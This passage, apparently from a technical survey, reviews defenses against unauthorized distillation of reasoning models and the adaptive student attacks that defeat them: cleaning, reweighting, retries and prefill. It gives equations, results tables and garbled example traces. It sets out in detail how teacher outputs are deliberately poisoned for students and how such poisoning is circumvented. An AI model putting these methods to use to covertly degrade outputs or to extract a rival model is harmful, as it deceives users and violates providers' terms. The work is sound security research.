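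Savani and colleagues print a trace from a setting at which the teacher was 70.8% accurate. Asked to work out a painter's monthly sales, the teacher began by repeating "fiber" and stating that its main role was to provide XML-RPC requests, then solved the problem correctly. At a milder setting, with 82% accuracy, another trace reads almost normally apart from a slip ("1000 minus 95") and a garbled sentence near the end. The teacher can therefore stay fairly accurate while its traces contain nonsense. The first trace also suggests that an attacker could separate the harmful text from the useful text, which later tests tried to do.

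The main experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. On GSM8K, a defense setting that lowered the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89% lowered the student's from 65% to 56%. Raising the temperature until the teacher lost the same one point did not lower the student's accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the undefended teacher scored 72% and its student up to 52%. When the defense lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 4%, the student's fell to as low as 40%.

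Savani and colleagues tested whether noise alone could explain these results. They shuffled the penalties among the tokens and flipped their signs at random, which kept the size of the disturbance but destroyed its direction. The real penalties gave a better trade-off than the shuffled ones, so the proxy's gradient contains useful information about a student from another family.

They also tracked the student's loss during training, which fell on the defended traces but rose on the teacher's held-out traces. They take this as confirmation that the defense poisons the student's reasoning. The change in loss is weaker evidence than the drop in accuracy, because a student that has learned to write odd text will predict normal text worse even if it can still do arithmetic.

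The derivation covers only one training step on one token, starting from the proxy's original parameters. The student trained for roughly 650 steps, going through about 5,200 traces four times in batches of 32. The derivation doesn't show that small harms add up over that many steps, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

### Mixing in a weaker model

Allouah and colleagues derive both antidistillation sampling and their own defense, Product-of-Experts, from a single optimization problem. Let $v(y)$ be the value to a student of training on response $y$ to a given prompt. The teacher wants to release responses of low average value without moving far from its usual distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It therefore chooses $\pi$ to minimize

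$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,v(y)+\frac1\lambda\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the usual distribution, and a larger $\lambda$ allows a larger change. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero, with a constant $c$ to make the probabilities sum to 1, gives

$$v(y)+\frac1\lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+c=0$$

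and therefore

$$\pi_{\text{rel}}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{-\lambda v(y)}$$

If $v$ measures how far one training step on $y$ would lower the student's loss, this is the rule that antidistillation sampling approximates. Allouah and colleagues use a cheaper measure that needs no gradient:

$$v(y)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)-\log\pi_{\text{stu}}(y)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{stu}}$ is the proxy student's distribution. The value is high when a response is much more likely under the teacher than under the proxy, which may mean that it contains something the proxy can't yet do. Substituting it into the rule gives

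$$\pi_{\text{rel}}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{stu}}(y)^{\lambda}$$

This is a geometric mixture of the teacher and the proxy. The teacher can't score every possible response, so it mixes the two models' probabilities one token at a time, with weight $\gamma$ on the proxy. Suppose the teacher gives 90% to a clever next step and 10% to a plain one, while the proxy gives them 20% and 80%. With $\gamma=0.65$, the chance of the clever step falls to about 47%.

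Nonsense that is unlikely under both models stays unlikely under the mixture, which helps explain why these traces are easier to read than those from antidistillation sampling. But the main tests gave the weaker model more than half the weight, with $\gamma$ set to 0.65 on GSM8K and 0.75 on MATH, where $\gamma=1$ would mean customers get only the weaker model.

Against a passive student on GSM8K, Product-of-Experts cut student accuracy from 57% to 39% and teacher accuracy from 87.2% to 81.6%. Antidistillation sampling cut student accuracy to 34% at about the same teacher accuracy. On MATH, both defenses cut student accuracy from 15% to 9% and lowered teacher accuracy by less than two points. With Product-of-Experts, generation took 1.64 times as long on GSM8K and 2.33 times as long on MATH, a smaller slowdown than with antidistillation sampling.

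The rule minimizes the average value of the responses as released, so it is the best choice only against a passive student. Against a student that gives more weight to valuable traces, the teacher should instead minimize a quantity that penalizes the occasional very useful trace more heavily. Allouah and colleagues prove that a best defense against such a student exists, but they do not derive Product-of-Experts from it.

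### Retraining the teacher

DOGe (defensive output generation) builds the defense into the teacher's parameters. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, explain that it fine-tunes only the last layer, which turns the teacher's internal vector into a logit for each possible token. The training objective rewards the teacher for solving the task and for making its token probabilities differ as much as possible from a proxy student's. The defense then adds no computation when the teacher generates each token, but the provider can't change its strength without retraining.

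A retrained teacher can still cost more to run if it writes longer replies. When *Antidistillation is Cheap* applied DOGe to Gemma 3 12B at the strongest setting before the output collapsed, the replies to 20 GSM8K problems averaged 1,465 tokens instead of 247. Many replies began with good reasoning, then repeated endlessly. A student trained on the unfiltered replies still scored 91%, because the useful part came first. This shows that a damaged-looking reply can still be good training data, but it doesn't refute DOGe's original results, since it is a rival's reproduction on a different teacher.

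Fang and colleagues (2026) propose defending APIs that return logits by passing the logits through a learned matrix before releasing them. They train the matrix to reduce the conditional mutual information between the input and the logits, which is roughly what the logits reveal about the prompt beyond the correct answer. The ratio between "garbage truck" and "carrot" in the BMW example is information of this kind. If the matrix leaves the text unchanged, the limit on defenses that keep the top answer also applies, and an attacker who trains on text alone is unaffected.

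### Rewriting the finished trace

A provider can also have another model edit the trace after the teacher finishes it. Ding and colleagues (2025) remove the teacher's self-talk, such as "wait, let me check", and put each intermediate conclusion before the reasoning that leads to it. In the cookie problem, the edited trace might say that there are 96 cookies, because 8 × 12 = 96. A reader can follow this easily, but a student that learns to write in this order has to produce 96 before doing the multiplication. Ma and colleagues judge that the method preserves meaning well but has a limited effect on distillation.

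Their own method gives the rewriting model more freedom. In the simplest version, they instruct it to make the trace unhelpful for distillation while keeping the correct final answer. To find a better instruction, they had another model propose candidates over five rounds. They scored each candidate by fine-tuning three proxy students on 100 rewritten GSM8K traces and measuring how much accuracy the students lost on 100 other problems. The best-scoring instruction was to use an "esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon" that a non-specialist would struggle to follow.

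With this instruction, the accuracy of a Qwen2.5-1.5B student fell from 74.9% to 13.6% on GSM8K and from 44.2% to 13.7% on MATH. The teacher's measured accuracy rose by about 3 points on GSM8K and 22 on MATH, because the rewriting model corrected some of its mistakes. The rewriting model, gpt-oss-120b, had 120 billion parameters, while the teacher had 7 billion. A provider that could run the larger model on every reply would have little reason to sell the smaller one.

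Rewriting still had a large effect on a passive student in two further tests, which were more realistic because the rewriting model was the same size as the teacher. The score of a Llama-3.2-3B student fell from 57.7% to 30.2% when both models had 7 billion parameters, and from 54.5% to 19.9% when both had 120 billion. The teacher lost less than one point in either test.

The difficult language may not be what makes the rewritten traces so harmful. Ma and colleagues also told the teacher to write in dense jargon from the start, and students trained on those traces scored within 3% of students trained on ordinary ones, though the 7-billion-parameter teacher may have followed the instruction poorly. Another possible explanation for the harm is that the rewriting model deleted most of the reasoning, as Allouah and colleagues found in the public GSM8K data. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the Llama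 student scored 8.6% after training on rewritten traces and 5.2% after training on final answers alone, so the student learned little more from the rewritten traces than from the answers.

Ma and colleagues report that the rewritten traces remain readable. A judging model scored them 3.83 out of 5, compared with 4.01 for the originals and 2.71 for antidistillation sampling. But the judge graded only MATH traces, so these scores don't show that a customer would find the shortened GSM8K traces useful.

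### Steering suspected attackers' replies

*Antidistillation is Cheap* leaves most replies alone and changes the style of replies to suspected attackers. For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called activations. To find the activations that go with a style, the provider has the teacher solve 200 problems in its usual way and again in the new style. It averages the activations over each set of replies, takes the difference between the averages, and scales it to length 1. If $\hat v$ is the result and $x$ is the activation at some token, the defense replaces $x$ with

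$$\tilde x=x+\alpha\|x\|\,\hat v$$

The strengths $\alpha$ range from 0.03 to 0.10, so each change is 3% to 10% of the activation's length. The defense makes these changes in two layers and stops after 50 to 150 tokens so the teacher can return to the problem.

The styles include informal notes, heavy jargon, an opening digression about an unrelated subject, and a wrong attempt that is then corrected. The provider chooses a style using a secret key and details of the request, so an attacker who repeats a prompt may get a different style each time.

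Mixing the four styles lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 9% to 11% for three of the four students and by 6% to 7% for the strongest, Qwen3-8B. Using the digression style alone did much more harm, lowering one student's accuracy by up to 32%. The teacher also scored highest on GSM8K with this style. Switching styles therefore gives up some protection against a passive student to make the defense harder to recognize. Accuracy fell much less on multiple-choice questions.

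This defense slows generation only modestly, by about 18% in a test on 20 problems. But it depends heavily on a separate system that identifies attackers, and *Antidistillation is Cheap* assumes that system exists without building it. When the defense altered half of the training replies or fewer, students did about as well as without it, and the damage became pronounced only at 75%. An attacker who gets half of the data through accounts the provider never suspects could therefore train a student almost as good as one trained on unaltered replies.

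### What the first evaluations left out

The table compares the tests that accompanied four of these defenses. The students learned by supervised fine-tuning in every case.

| | Antidistillation sampling | Product-of-Experts | Trace rewriting | Style steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Savani and colleagues | Allouah and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | *Antidistillation is Cheap* |
| Teacher | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B; gpt-oss-120b in one test | Gemma 3 12B |
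| Proxy | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B; 1.5B in a side test | Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 3 1B | None |
| Students | Llama-3.2-3B; Qwen in a side test | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B; Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in a side test | Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B |
| Queries per prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data cleaning | None | None; simple filters in a side test | None | Removes endless loops and replies without a final answer |
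| Passes over the data | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Subjects | Mathematics, general knowledge | Mathematics | Mathematics, general knowledge | Mathematics, science, common sense |
| Adaptive tests | None | Reweighting traces | Paraphrasing, weighting key steps, answers only | Paraphrasing, rewriting with a stronger model |

Three of the four evaluations train the student with nearly the same settings. Savani and colleagues searched for the settings that gave the student the largest gain on MATH. Ma and colleagues copied those settings to make their results comparable, and Allouah and colleagues stayed close to them. Any weakness in the settings therefore affects all three evaluations. A real attacker would search again on the defended traces, where other settings may work better.

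Small differences in training can change a student's score about as much as a mild defense does. With the same teacher and student and no defense, the student scored 65% on GSM8K in Savani and colleagues' test but about 57% in the other two. That eight-point gap is almost as large as the nine-point drop that antidistillation sampling caused in the student's score when it lowered the teacher's by one point.

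The Llama student comes from a different family than the Qwen proxy, but the two models are the same size, and both are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. A well-funded attacker would probably start from a more capable model. Ma and colleagues also tested instruction-tuned students and found that the defense hurt their performance too. Their three main students, from weakest to strongest, lost 24, 49 and 61 points on GSM8K. They conclude that the defense hurts stronger students more, but those students also had higher scores without the defense. The three kept 20%, 15% and 18% of their undefended scores, which shows no clear trend. Under style steering, the strongest student lost the least.

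The choice of student also limits what a test can detect. When trained on undefended traces, Llama-3.2-3B reached only about 15% on MATH, while the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 44%. The Llama student's accuracy is already so low that a defense has little room to reduce it.

In all four evaluations, the attacker sends each prompt only once. This matters most for randomized defenses such as antidistillation sampling, which may ruin one reply to a prompt and leave the next almost untouched.

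Comparing defenses is also difficult because each team has to adapt its rivals' methods. *Antidistillation is Cheap* reports that, after cleaning, its defense protects about as well as antidistillation sampling and DOGe. For antidistillation sampling, its experiments paired a Gemma teacher with a Qwen proxy, and the two models split text into tokens differently. The method adds the proxy's penalty for each token to the teacher's score for the same token, so this mismatch may have damaged the output. Almost a fifth of the replies under antidistillation sampling had no final answer, compared with 1% under style steering.

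The additional subjects in these tests are all multiple-choice questions, which provide little evidence about programs, essays or long conversations. In Jiang's *DistillGuard*, which also covered coding and conversation, removing the reasoning badly hurt the student's performance in mathematics but not in coding. A program is an answer that also shows most of the working, so a defense that hides reasoning may make it harder to copy a model's mathematical ability but not its coding ability.

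## Antidistillation sampling retested: filtering, reweighting and repeated queries

In 2026, two research teams tested antidistillation sampling against students that adapt how they collect or use the traces. Both teams used the same teacher, proxy and student models as Savani and colleagues. Allouah and colleagues gave more weight to the traces that helped the student most, while Libon and colleagues cleaned the traces and repeated some of the queries.

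### The distillation game

Allouah and colleagues treat distillation as a game in which the provider moves first. The provider chooses $\pi_{\text{rel}}$, the distribution of responses the teacher releases. The attacker sees the responses and chooses $\pi_{\text{eff}}$, the distribution the student effectively trains on. If $v(x,y)$ is the value to the student of training on response $y$ to prompt $x$, the game is

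$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\ \max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[v(x,y)\right]$$

where the average is over prompts and over responses drawn from $\pi_{\text{eff}}$. The provider may move only a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\varepsilon$ from the teacher's ordinary distribution, because customers still need good answers, and the attacker may move only $\rho$ from the released one.

The attacker's best response to a fixed release has a simple form. For a single prompt, a multiplier $1/\eta$ can replace the limit $\rho$, so the attacker maximizes

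$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,v(y)-\frac1\eta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{rel}})$$

Now define

$$\pi_\eta(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{rel}}(y)\,e^{\eta v(y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{rel}}(y)\,e^{\eta v(y)}$$

Taking logarithms, solving for $v(y)$ and substituting turns the attacker's objective into

$$\frac1\eta\log Z-\frac1\eta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\eta)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative and equals zero only at $\pi=\pi_\eta$. The attacker should therefore weight each trace in proportion to $e^{\eta v}$. At $\eta=0$ the student is passive, and a larger $\eta$ makes it more selective.

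Suppose a tenth of the traces escape the defense and have a value of 6, while the rest are slightly harmful, with a value of −1. The average is −0.3, so a passive student is better off without the data. An attacker who reweights the traces with $\eta=0.5$ gives the clean tenth 79% of the weight, which raises the average to 4.5. A defense that gave every trace a value of 0 would look worse in a passive test but would protect far better against this attacker. Antidistillation sampling damages some traces much more than others, so it may be especially vulnerable to reweighting.

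### Training on weighted traces

To use this rule, the attacker has to estimate each trace's value. Allouah and colleagues use

$$v(x,y)=-\big\langle\nabla L(\theta),\ \nabla\log p(y\mid x;\theta)\big\rangle$$

where $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters and $L$ is its loss on held-out problems. A positive value means that a small training step on the trace would lower that loss. Antidistillation sampling tries to make the same kind of quantity negative, but the defender has to calculate it on a proxy with fixed parameters. The attacker can calculate it on the actual student and update it throughout training.

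At each step, the algorithm takes a small batch of traces and computes the gradient of the held-out loss. It then computes a gradient for each trace, takes the inner product of the two, and converts the resulting values into weights:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\eta v_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta v_j}}$$

The student takes one training step on the weighted batch, then repeats the process with its new parameters. This takes more computation than ordinary fine-tuning but no additional API calls. The experiments used $\eta=0.5$ and batches of six traces. For GSM8K, the team split the problems into 5,238 for training, 2,246 held out to compute the weights, and 1,319 for testing. The corresponding numbers for MATH were 5,000, 2,500 and 5,000.

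One trace with a high weight correctly worked out that Jack had driven 999,000 miles in nine years. A trace with a low weight began with a sensible sentence about a spaceship's speed and then repeated the word "raiding" hundreds of times.

The algorithm only approximates the best response, because it compares each trace with the five others in its batch instead of with the whole collection. If all six are garbled, their weights still add up to 1, so the student trains on the least bad of them as strongly as it would on good traces. An attacker who scored the whole collection first could discard such batches and would probably do better.

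### How much accuracy the weights recovered

The table gives means and standard errors over three random seeds.

| Benchmark and defense | Teacher accuracy | Passive student | Weighted student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2% ± 0.04 | 57.2% ± 0.3 | 56.7% ± 0.2 | 1.00× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.1% ± 0.4 | 34.3% ± 0.2 | 51.5% ± 1.5 | 2.93× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 81.6% ± 0.5 | 39.3% ± 3.3 | 49.5% ± 1.2 | 1.64× |
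| MATH, none | 61.8% ± 0.3 | 15.2% ± 0.3 | 15.3% ± 0.4 | 1.00× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2% ± 0.4 | 9.0% ± 1.3 | 13.5% ± 1.0 | 3.85× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60.1% ± 0.5 | 9.0% ± 2.9 | 12.9% ± 1.1 | 2.33× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the passive student's score by 23 points, and weighting recovered 17 of them. Product-of-Experts, which mixes the teacher's token probabilities with the proxy's, lowered the score by 18 points, and weighting recovered 10. Weighting made almost no difference to students trained on undefended traces. This control shows that weighting isn't simply a better way to train any student.

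The remaining protection reduces accuracy for customers about as much as for the attacker. At this setting, antidistillation sampling lowers the teacher's accuracy by 5.1 points and the weighted student's by 5.2. The passive test had suggested that the attacker would lose more than four points for every point the customers lost.

The retained gain depends on an uncertain baseline. Allouah and colleagues report that the student scored only 0.76% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, which probably reflects trouble with the answer format more than an inability to do arithmetic. With that baseline, the retained gain under antidistillation sampling is 0.59 for the passive student and 0.91 for the weighted one. With a fairer baseline, assumed here to be 25%, the passive student's retained gain would drop to 0.29, but the weighted student's would drop only to 0.83.

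The results for MATH are less certain. Weighting raised accuracy by 4.5 points under antidistillation sampling, with a standard error of about 1.6, and by 3.9 points under Product-of-Experts, with a standard error of about 3.1. With only three seeds, the second gain could easily be chance. The weighted student trained under antidistillation sampling scored 1.8 points below the undefended one, with a standard error of 1.1, so it is unclear whether any protection is left.

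The passive result on MATH also overstates the protection. In a separate experiment, Allouah and colleagues trained the same student on questions and answers without any reasoning, and it reached 11.25% on MATH. An attacker whose student scored 9% on the defended traces could therefore probably do better by deleting the reasoning. The comparison isn't exact, because about 39% of the defended teacher's answers are wrong, while the question-and-answer pairs were presumably correct. On GSM8K, the student trained without reasoning reached only 3.4%, so the defended traces were clearly still useful there.

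Reweighting is the only adaptation in this experiment, so the weighted students' scores are a lower bound on what an attacker with more options could reach. The bound applies only to attackers who have held-out problems with solutions, which they need to compute the weights. Other attackers might score below 51.5%.

### Readability

A customer may also want to read the traces. Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade how easily a reader could check each step. Product-of-Experts produced more high-scoring traces than antidistillation sampling on both benchmarks, and its scores were closer to the undefended teacher's.

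To check the model's grades, a person graded ten traces from each kind of teacher. The weighted kappa between the two sets of grades was 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's grades averaged 0.13 points higher than the person's. The agreement supports the broad ranking, but thirty traces are too few to detect a small bias toward one defense.

One problem was to find how many seats would stay empty on a plane. The trace from antidistillation sampling repeated the word "raid" and restated the question without solving it, while the Product-of-Experts trace solved it in four short steps. Product-of-Experts also sometimes found a shorter route than the undefended teacher. Given $f(xy)=f(x)/y$ and $f(30)=20$, the undefended teacher first derived a general formula for $f$, while Product-of-Experts found $f(40)$ directly by setting $x=30$ and $y=4/3$. Shorter and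 clearer traces are good for customers, but they may also be easier for a student model to learn from.

### Simple filters and a smaller proxy

An attacker may not need gradients to find a low-value trace if it consists mostly of one repeated word. To test this, Allouah and colleagues generated new GSM8K traces at slightly different strengths and removed any that contained characters from an unexpected script or a token repeated more than eight times in a row. The filter raised the passive student's accuracy by 2.6 points under antidistillation sampling and 5.5 points under Product-of-Experts. Weighted students trained on the unfiltered traces reached 51.0% and 49.2%, still 15.7 and 12.7 points higher than the filtered students, so the weights evidently reflect more than these two kinds of damage.

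This doesn't show that cleaning is a weak attack in general. The filter discards a whole trace for one bad passage, even if the trace also contains a complete solution. It also misses repeated phrases of several words, because no single token appears twice in a row.

Another test replaced the defender's proxy with one half the size, Qwen2.5-1.5B. At the original strength, antidistillation sampling ruined the teacher's performance, and both students scored about 1%. Weighting can't help when almost no traces are usable. After the team reduced the strength to restore the teacher's score to 81.6%, the passive student scored 39.8% and the weighted one 51.7%. Under Product-of-Experts, with the teacher at 78.0%, the passive student scored 45.2% and the weighted one 52.9%.

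The smaller proxy made antidistillation sampling about five points less protective against a passive student, but made almost no difference against the weighted student (51.7% compared with 51.5%). A provider that relied on the passive test might therefore pay to run a larger proxy that gives no extra protection against an adaptive attacker. This conclusion is tentative because the smaller proxy's results have no standard errors.

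### Deleting repeated text

Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on 5,231 GSM8K problems at five strengths, with $\lambda$ from 0.0553 to 0.107. The teacher kept at least 70% accuracy at every strength. In the original setup, lowering the teacher's accuracy by about 20% lowered the student's by about 40%, leaving the student below the undistilled baseline.

Much of that damage came from text that is easy to recognize. Under antidistillation sampling, the teacher sometimes starts repeating a meaningless token. Each repetition makes another more likely, and the teacher often continues until it reaches the length limit. In one trace, it correctly works out that Larry spends 72 minutes a day on his dog, then writes "xD" over and over on separate lines. A passive student is trained to predict those lines as well as the solution.

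The cleaning script makes three passes through each trace. It reduces runs of five or more identical characters to one character, deletes consecutive identical lines, and reduces repeated phrases of up to six tokens to a single copy. Unlike the filter that Allouah and colleagues tested, it keeps the rest of the trace. Cleaning alone raised the student above the undistilled baseline at all five strengths, without extra queries or knowledge of the defense.

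Libon and colleagues also compared several other ways to process the traces:

- Deleting the tokens that GPT-4o mini marked as noise, in addition to the repetitions, worked about as well as anything they tried. The student's accuracy then fell by roughly one point for each point the teacher lost.
- Having the student model itself rewrite the traces gave similar results at the settings where the teacher stayed accurate.
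- Discarding traces with wrong answers helped only slightly.
- Adding phrases such as "wait" and "let me think" to the cleaned text made little difference.
- Removing tokens that the student found improbable made the cleaned text worse as training data.

They allowed GPT-4o mini only to delete tokens so that it couldn't add knowledge of its own. That is a sensible precaution, but a capable model can still use its knowledge of arithmetic to decide which steps to remove. The student's own rewriting avoids this problem because it uses no outside model.

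### Repeating the queries

An attacker can also retry a prompt when the answer is wrong. Libon and colleagues first kept the total at 5,231 calls and allowed up to one, two or three retries per failed prompt. More of the collected answers were correct, but they covered fewer problems. Once the attacker had deleted repeated text from the answers, students did about as well with retries as without them. Discarding wrong answers had also helped little, so wrong answers probably hurt the student less than the garbled text did.

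Retries were much more useful when the attacker had extra calls. The team raised the budget in steps to four times the number of prompts, or 20,924 calls, and allowed two retries for each failed prompt. At the three mildest defense strengths, with about 10,500 calls, or two per prompt, the student was almost as accurate as one trained on ordinary temperature sampling. Limiting the attacker to one retry gave very similar results.

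At the stronger settings, Libon and colleagues report near-complete recovery with the matched-utility budget, which is the number of calls an honest customer would need to get correct answers. They estimated this by interpolating between the budgets they tested. At settings so strong that the teacher became useless to most customers, extra calls hardly helped the attacker, because the answers to those calls were also bad.

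The team applied the same cleaning and retries to traces from temperature sampling and found almost no improvement. Like the result for undefended students in the weighting experiment, this suggests that the attack helps mostly by undoing the damage from the defense.

### Fixing the first word

To test response prefill, Libon and colleagues started every reply with the word "First" and left the rest of the attack unchanged. Student accuracy rose by about five more points at every query budget. At the larger budgets and at all five strengths, the student nearly matched one trained on ordinary temperature sampling.

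One word can have this effect because the defense changes the teacher's choice most easily when the teacher is unsure what to write. Suppose the teacher's most likely next token is $a$, with probability $p_a$, and the defense favors another token $b$. At a temperature of 1, $b$ becomes more likely than $a$ when

$$\lambda\big(\hat\Delta_b-\hat\Delta_a\big)>\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the defense's estimate of how harmful each token is to a student. If $p_a$ is 50% and $p_b$ is 30%, the right-hand side is 0.51. If they are 90% and 8%, it is 2.42. A push of 1 therefore changes the most likely token in the first case but not in the second.

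Libon and colleagues measured the teacher's uncertainty throughout the traces and found that the prefilled first word lowered it at later positions too, so the defense changed the most likely token less often. The defense also tends to insert nonsense at the start of a trace, which a fixed first word prevents.

In one problem, Alexis has \$200, spends \$143 on clothes and an unknown amount on shoes, and has \$16 left. Without the prefill, the teacher added up the clothes incorrectly and repeatedly gave \$129 as the price of the shoes. When its trace was prefilled with "First", it still contained a few stray words but reached the right answer, \$41.

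A provider can stop this attack by not offering prefill. Libon and colleagues expect the defense to weaken in the same way under any other input that makes the teacher more certain, but they tested only prefill. An ordinary instruction to begin with "First" might help the attacker less than prefill, because the defense could still change the opening token.

### What the attackers had to know

The weighted student needs held-out problems with solutions that resemble the task. A company that trains language models would probably have these for school mathematics, but perhaps not for a specialized skill that only the teacher has. The passive student doesn't get the 2,246 held-out GSM8K problems that the weighted student uses. The weighted student never trains on their solutions directly, so most of what it learns must come from the released traces. But a real attacker could add those solutions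 to the training data, and the experiment doesn't show how well a passive student would do if it also trained on them.

An attacker who repeats failed queries must be able to recognize a wrong answer, which is possible on GSM8K because the reference answers are public. Without them, an attacker could ask three times and keep the majority answer. If the teacher is right 70% of the time on every prompt and no two wrong answers match, at least two of the three replies are correct for 78% of prompts. With the reference answers, the attacker needs only one correct reply in three, which happens for 97% of prompts. The reference answers therefore help, but an attacker without them can still delete the repeated text.

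Neither study shows what would happen with a large commercial teacher, a stronger student, or tasks such as programming. Both used the same three models and the GSM8K benchmark, so their agreement is weak evidence about other settings. Allouah and colleagues also tested on MATH, but the student was weak there even without a defense.

### What is left of the original claim

Allouah and colleagues found again that antidistillation sampling hurts a student that trains on the raw traces much more than it hurts the teacher. Savani and colleagues' shuffled-penalty test still supports their claim that the proxy's gradient identifies tokens that harm a student from another family. But students recovered most of the lost accuracy from the same traces after weighting, and much of it after cleaning, even though the two methods rely on different information. The low student scores therefore don't mean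 that the traces had lost most of their value as training data.

An attacker could combine cleaning, weighting and extra queries. If a trace has a good solution but a garbled ending, cleaning can remove the ending and keep the solution, whereas weighting gives the whole trace a single score. Extra queries would supply more traces to choose from. Neither team tested this combination, so the best attacker with these resources may do better than either study shows.

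The defender could also adapt. The distillation game implies that a provider facing a selective attacker should minimize the average of

$$\log\sum_y\pi_{\text{rel}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta v(x,y)}$$

instead of the average value of the released traces. A provider could also stop the teacher when it starts repeating itself, which would save computation and spare customers the nonsense. But that would do part of the attacker's cleaning, so the provider would have to find a form of damage that is harder to recognize and that customers can still tolerate.

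Allouah and colleagues conclude that strong distillation remains difficult to stop, and the evidence supports this well for these models and grade-school problems. At a setting where customers lose about five points of accuracy, an attacker who weights the traces also loses about five points, and one who can make twice as many calls may lose less.

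## Other student training recipes: cleaning, rewriting and rebuilding the data

Deleting repeated text and reweighting traces worked against antidistillation sampling because many of its traces still contained a good solution. It is less obvious what to delete when a defense replaces the teacher's text, as trace rewriting does, or surrounds the solution with jargon or digressions, as style steering does. An attacker can respond by rewriting the traces, changing how the student learns from them, or using another model to rebuild missing steps.

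The table lists the main choices in a student recipe and how each might affect a defense that a provider tuned on one proxy student.

| Choice | Why the defense might fail | Why it might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and size | The damage may be specific to the proxy | Different models may learn from text in similar ways |
| Cleaning and paraphrasing | Rewording may remove the pattern that harms students | It can't restore steps that the trace lacks |
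| Rewriting with a capable model | That model can reorder the steps and fill gaps | It may guess wrongly on problems it can't solve |
| Mixing in clean data | Clean examples may teach the skill by themselves | Clean data may be scarce for that skill |
| Training objective | The defense may assume that every token counts equally | No objective can recover missing steps |
| Later reinforcement learning | The student practices on its own solutions, which the provider can't alter | A very weak student rarely finds a correct solution to learn from |

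### Students from other model families

Ma and colleagues tried two ways of altering traces, one of which depends heavily on a single proxy. It changes the trace's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. If $E$ stands for these embeddings, one training step on the trace moves the proxy's parameters to

$$\theta'(E)=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;E)$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss and $\eta$ is the step size. The defender looks for small changes to $E$ that raise the proxy's loss on held-out problems after this step. Ma and colleagues made ten rounds of changes, kept every number within 0.25 of its original value, and then replaced each altered embedding with the nearest real token. On GSM8K, this changed over 100 tokens per trace on average.

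The edited traces hurt students' performance, but less than traces rewritten by a language model with a well-chosen instruction. Poor transfer could explain the difference, because the edits depended on the parameters of one model, Qwen2.5-3B, while the instruction had been selected for its effect on three proxies. The difference could also arise because the instruction didn't limit how much of the trace the rewriting model could change. Training Qwen2.5-3B on the edited traces would help separate these explanations. If its performance fell much more than that of the other students, the damage was specific to the proxy.

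Style steering uses no proxy, but its effect still depends on the student. *Antidistillation is Cheap* reports that on MATH, a wrong attempt followed by a correction generally harmed students most, but Llama-3.1-8B was harmed most by informal notes. A provider that chose its style by testing on Qwen would therefore miss the most harmful style for this Llama model.

These tests provide fair evidence that the damage carries over between families of small models, but little evidence about larger models, because none of the students had more than 8 billion parameters.

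### Paraphrasing and weighting key steps

Ma and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks on their trace-rewriting defense. In the first, the attacker ran the rewritten traces through Parrot, a tool that paraphrases sentences, before training the student. This student did even worse than one trained directly on the rewritten traces. They explain that paraphrasing further damages the structure of the reasoning.

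Their watermark experiments suggest that Parrot is a poor tool for cleaning traces. They hid a marker phrase in 10% of otherwise ordinary traces and paraphrased the traces with Parrot. Student accuracy fell there too, although these traces had not been altered to make them worse for training. Parrot's failure to clean the rewritten traces is therefore weak evidence that the defense resists cleaning.

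The second attack used KPOD, a training method that gives more weight to the most informative steps in a trace. It also produced a worse student than ordinary fine-tuning did. The rewriting may have removed those steps, as the two-word traces in the public GSM8K data suggest, which would explain the result. Weighting whole traces by how much they help might still work, and Allouah and colleagues note that the original evaluation did not test this.

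Ma and colleagues also conclude that training on final answers alone never does better than training on rewritten traces, but in their MATH results Llama-3.2-1B scored 6.5% with answers alone and 5.3% with rewritten traces.

*Antidistillation is Cheap* tested its style-steering defense against DIPPER, a stronger paraphraser that can replace words and reorder sentences across a whole paragraph. Students trained on the paraphrased GSM8K traces remained less accurate than those trained on undefended ones. Reordering sentences may itself harm mathematical traces, where each step uses earlier results. The experiment did not include undefended traces paraphrased with DIPPER, so it doesn't show how much damage DIPPER did on its own.

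The defenses' designers chose all three attacks, which used existing tools built for other purposes. Ma and colleagues didn't try the more obvious attack of asking a capable language model to write the solution out clearly, so their results show only that the defense survived two weak attacks.

### Rewriting with a capable model

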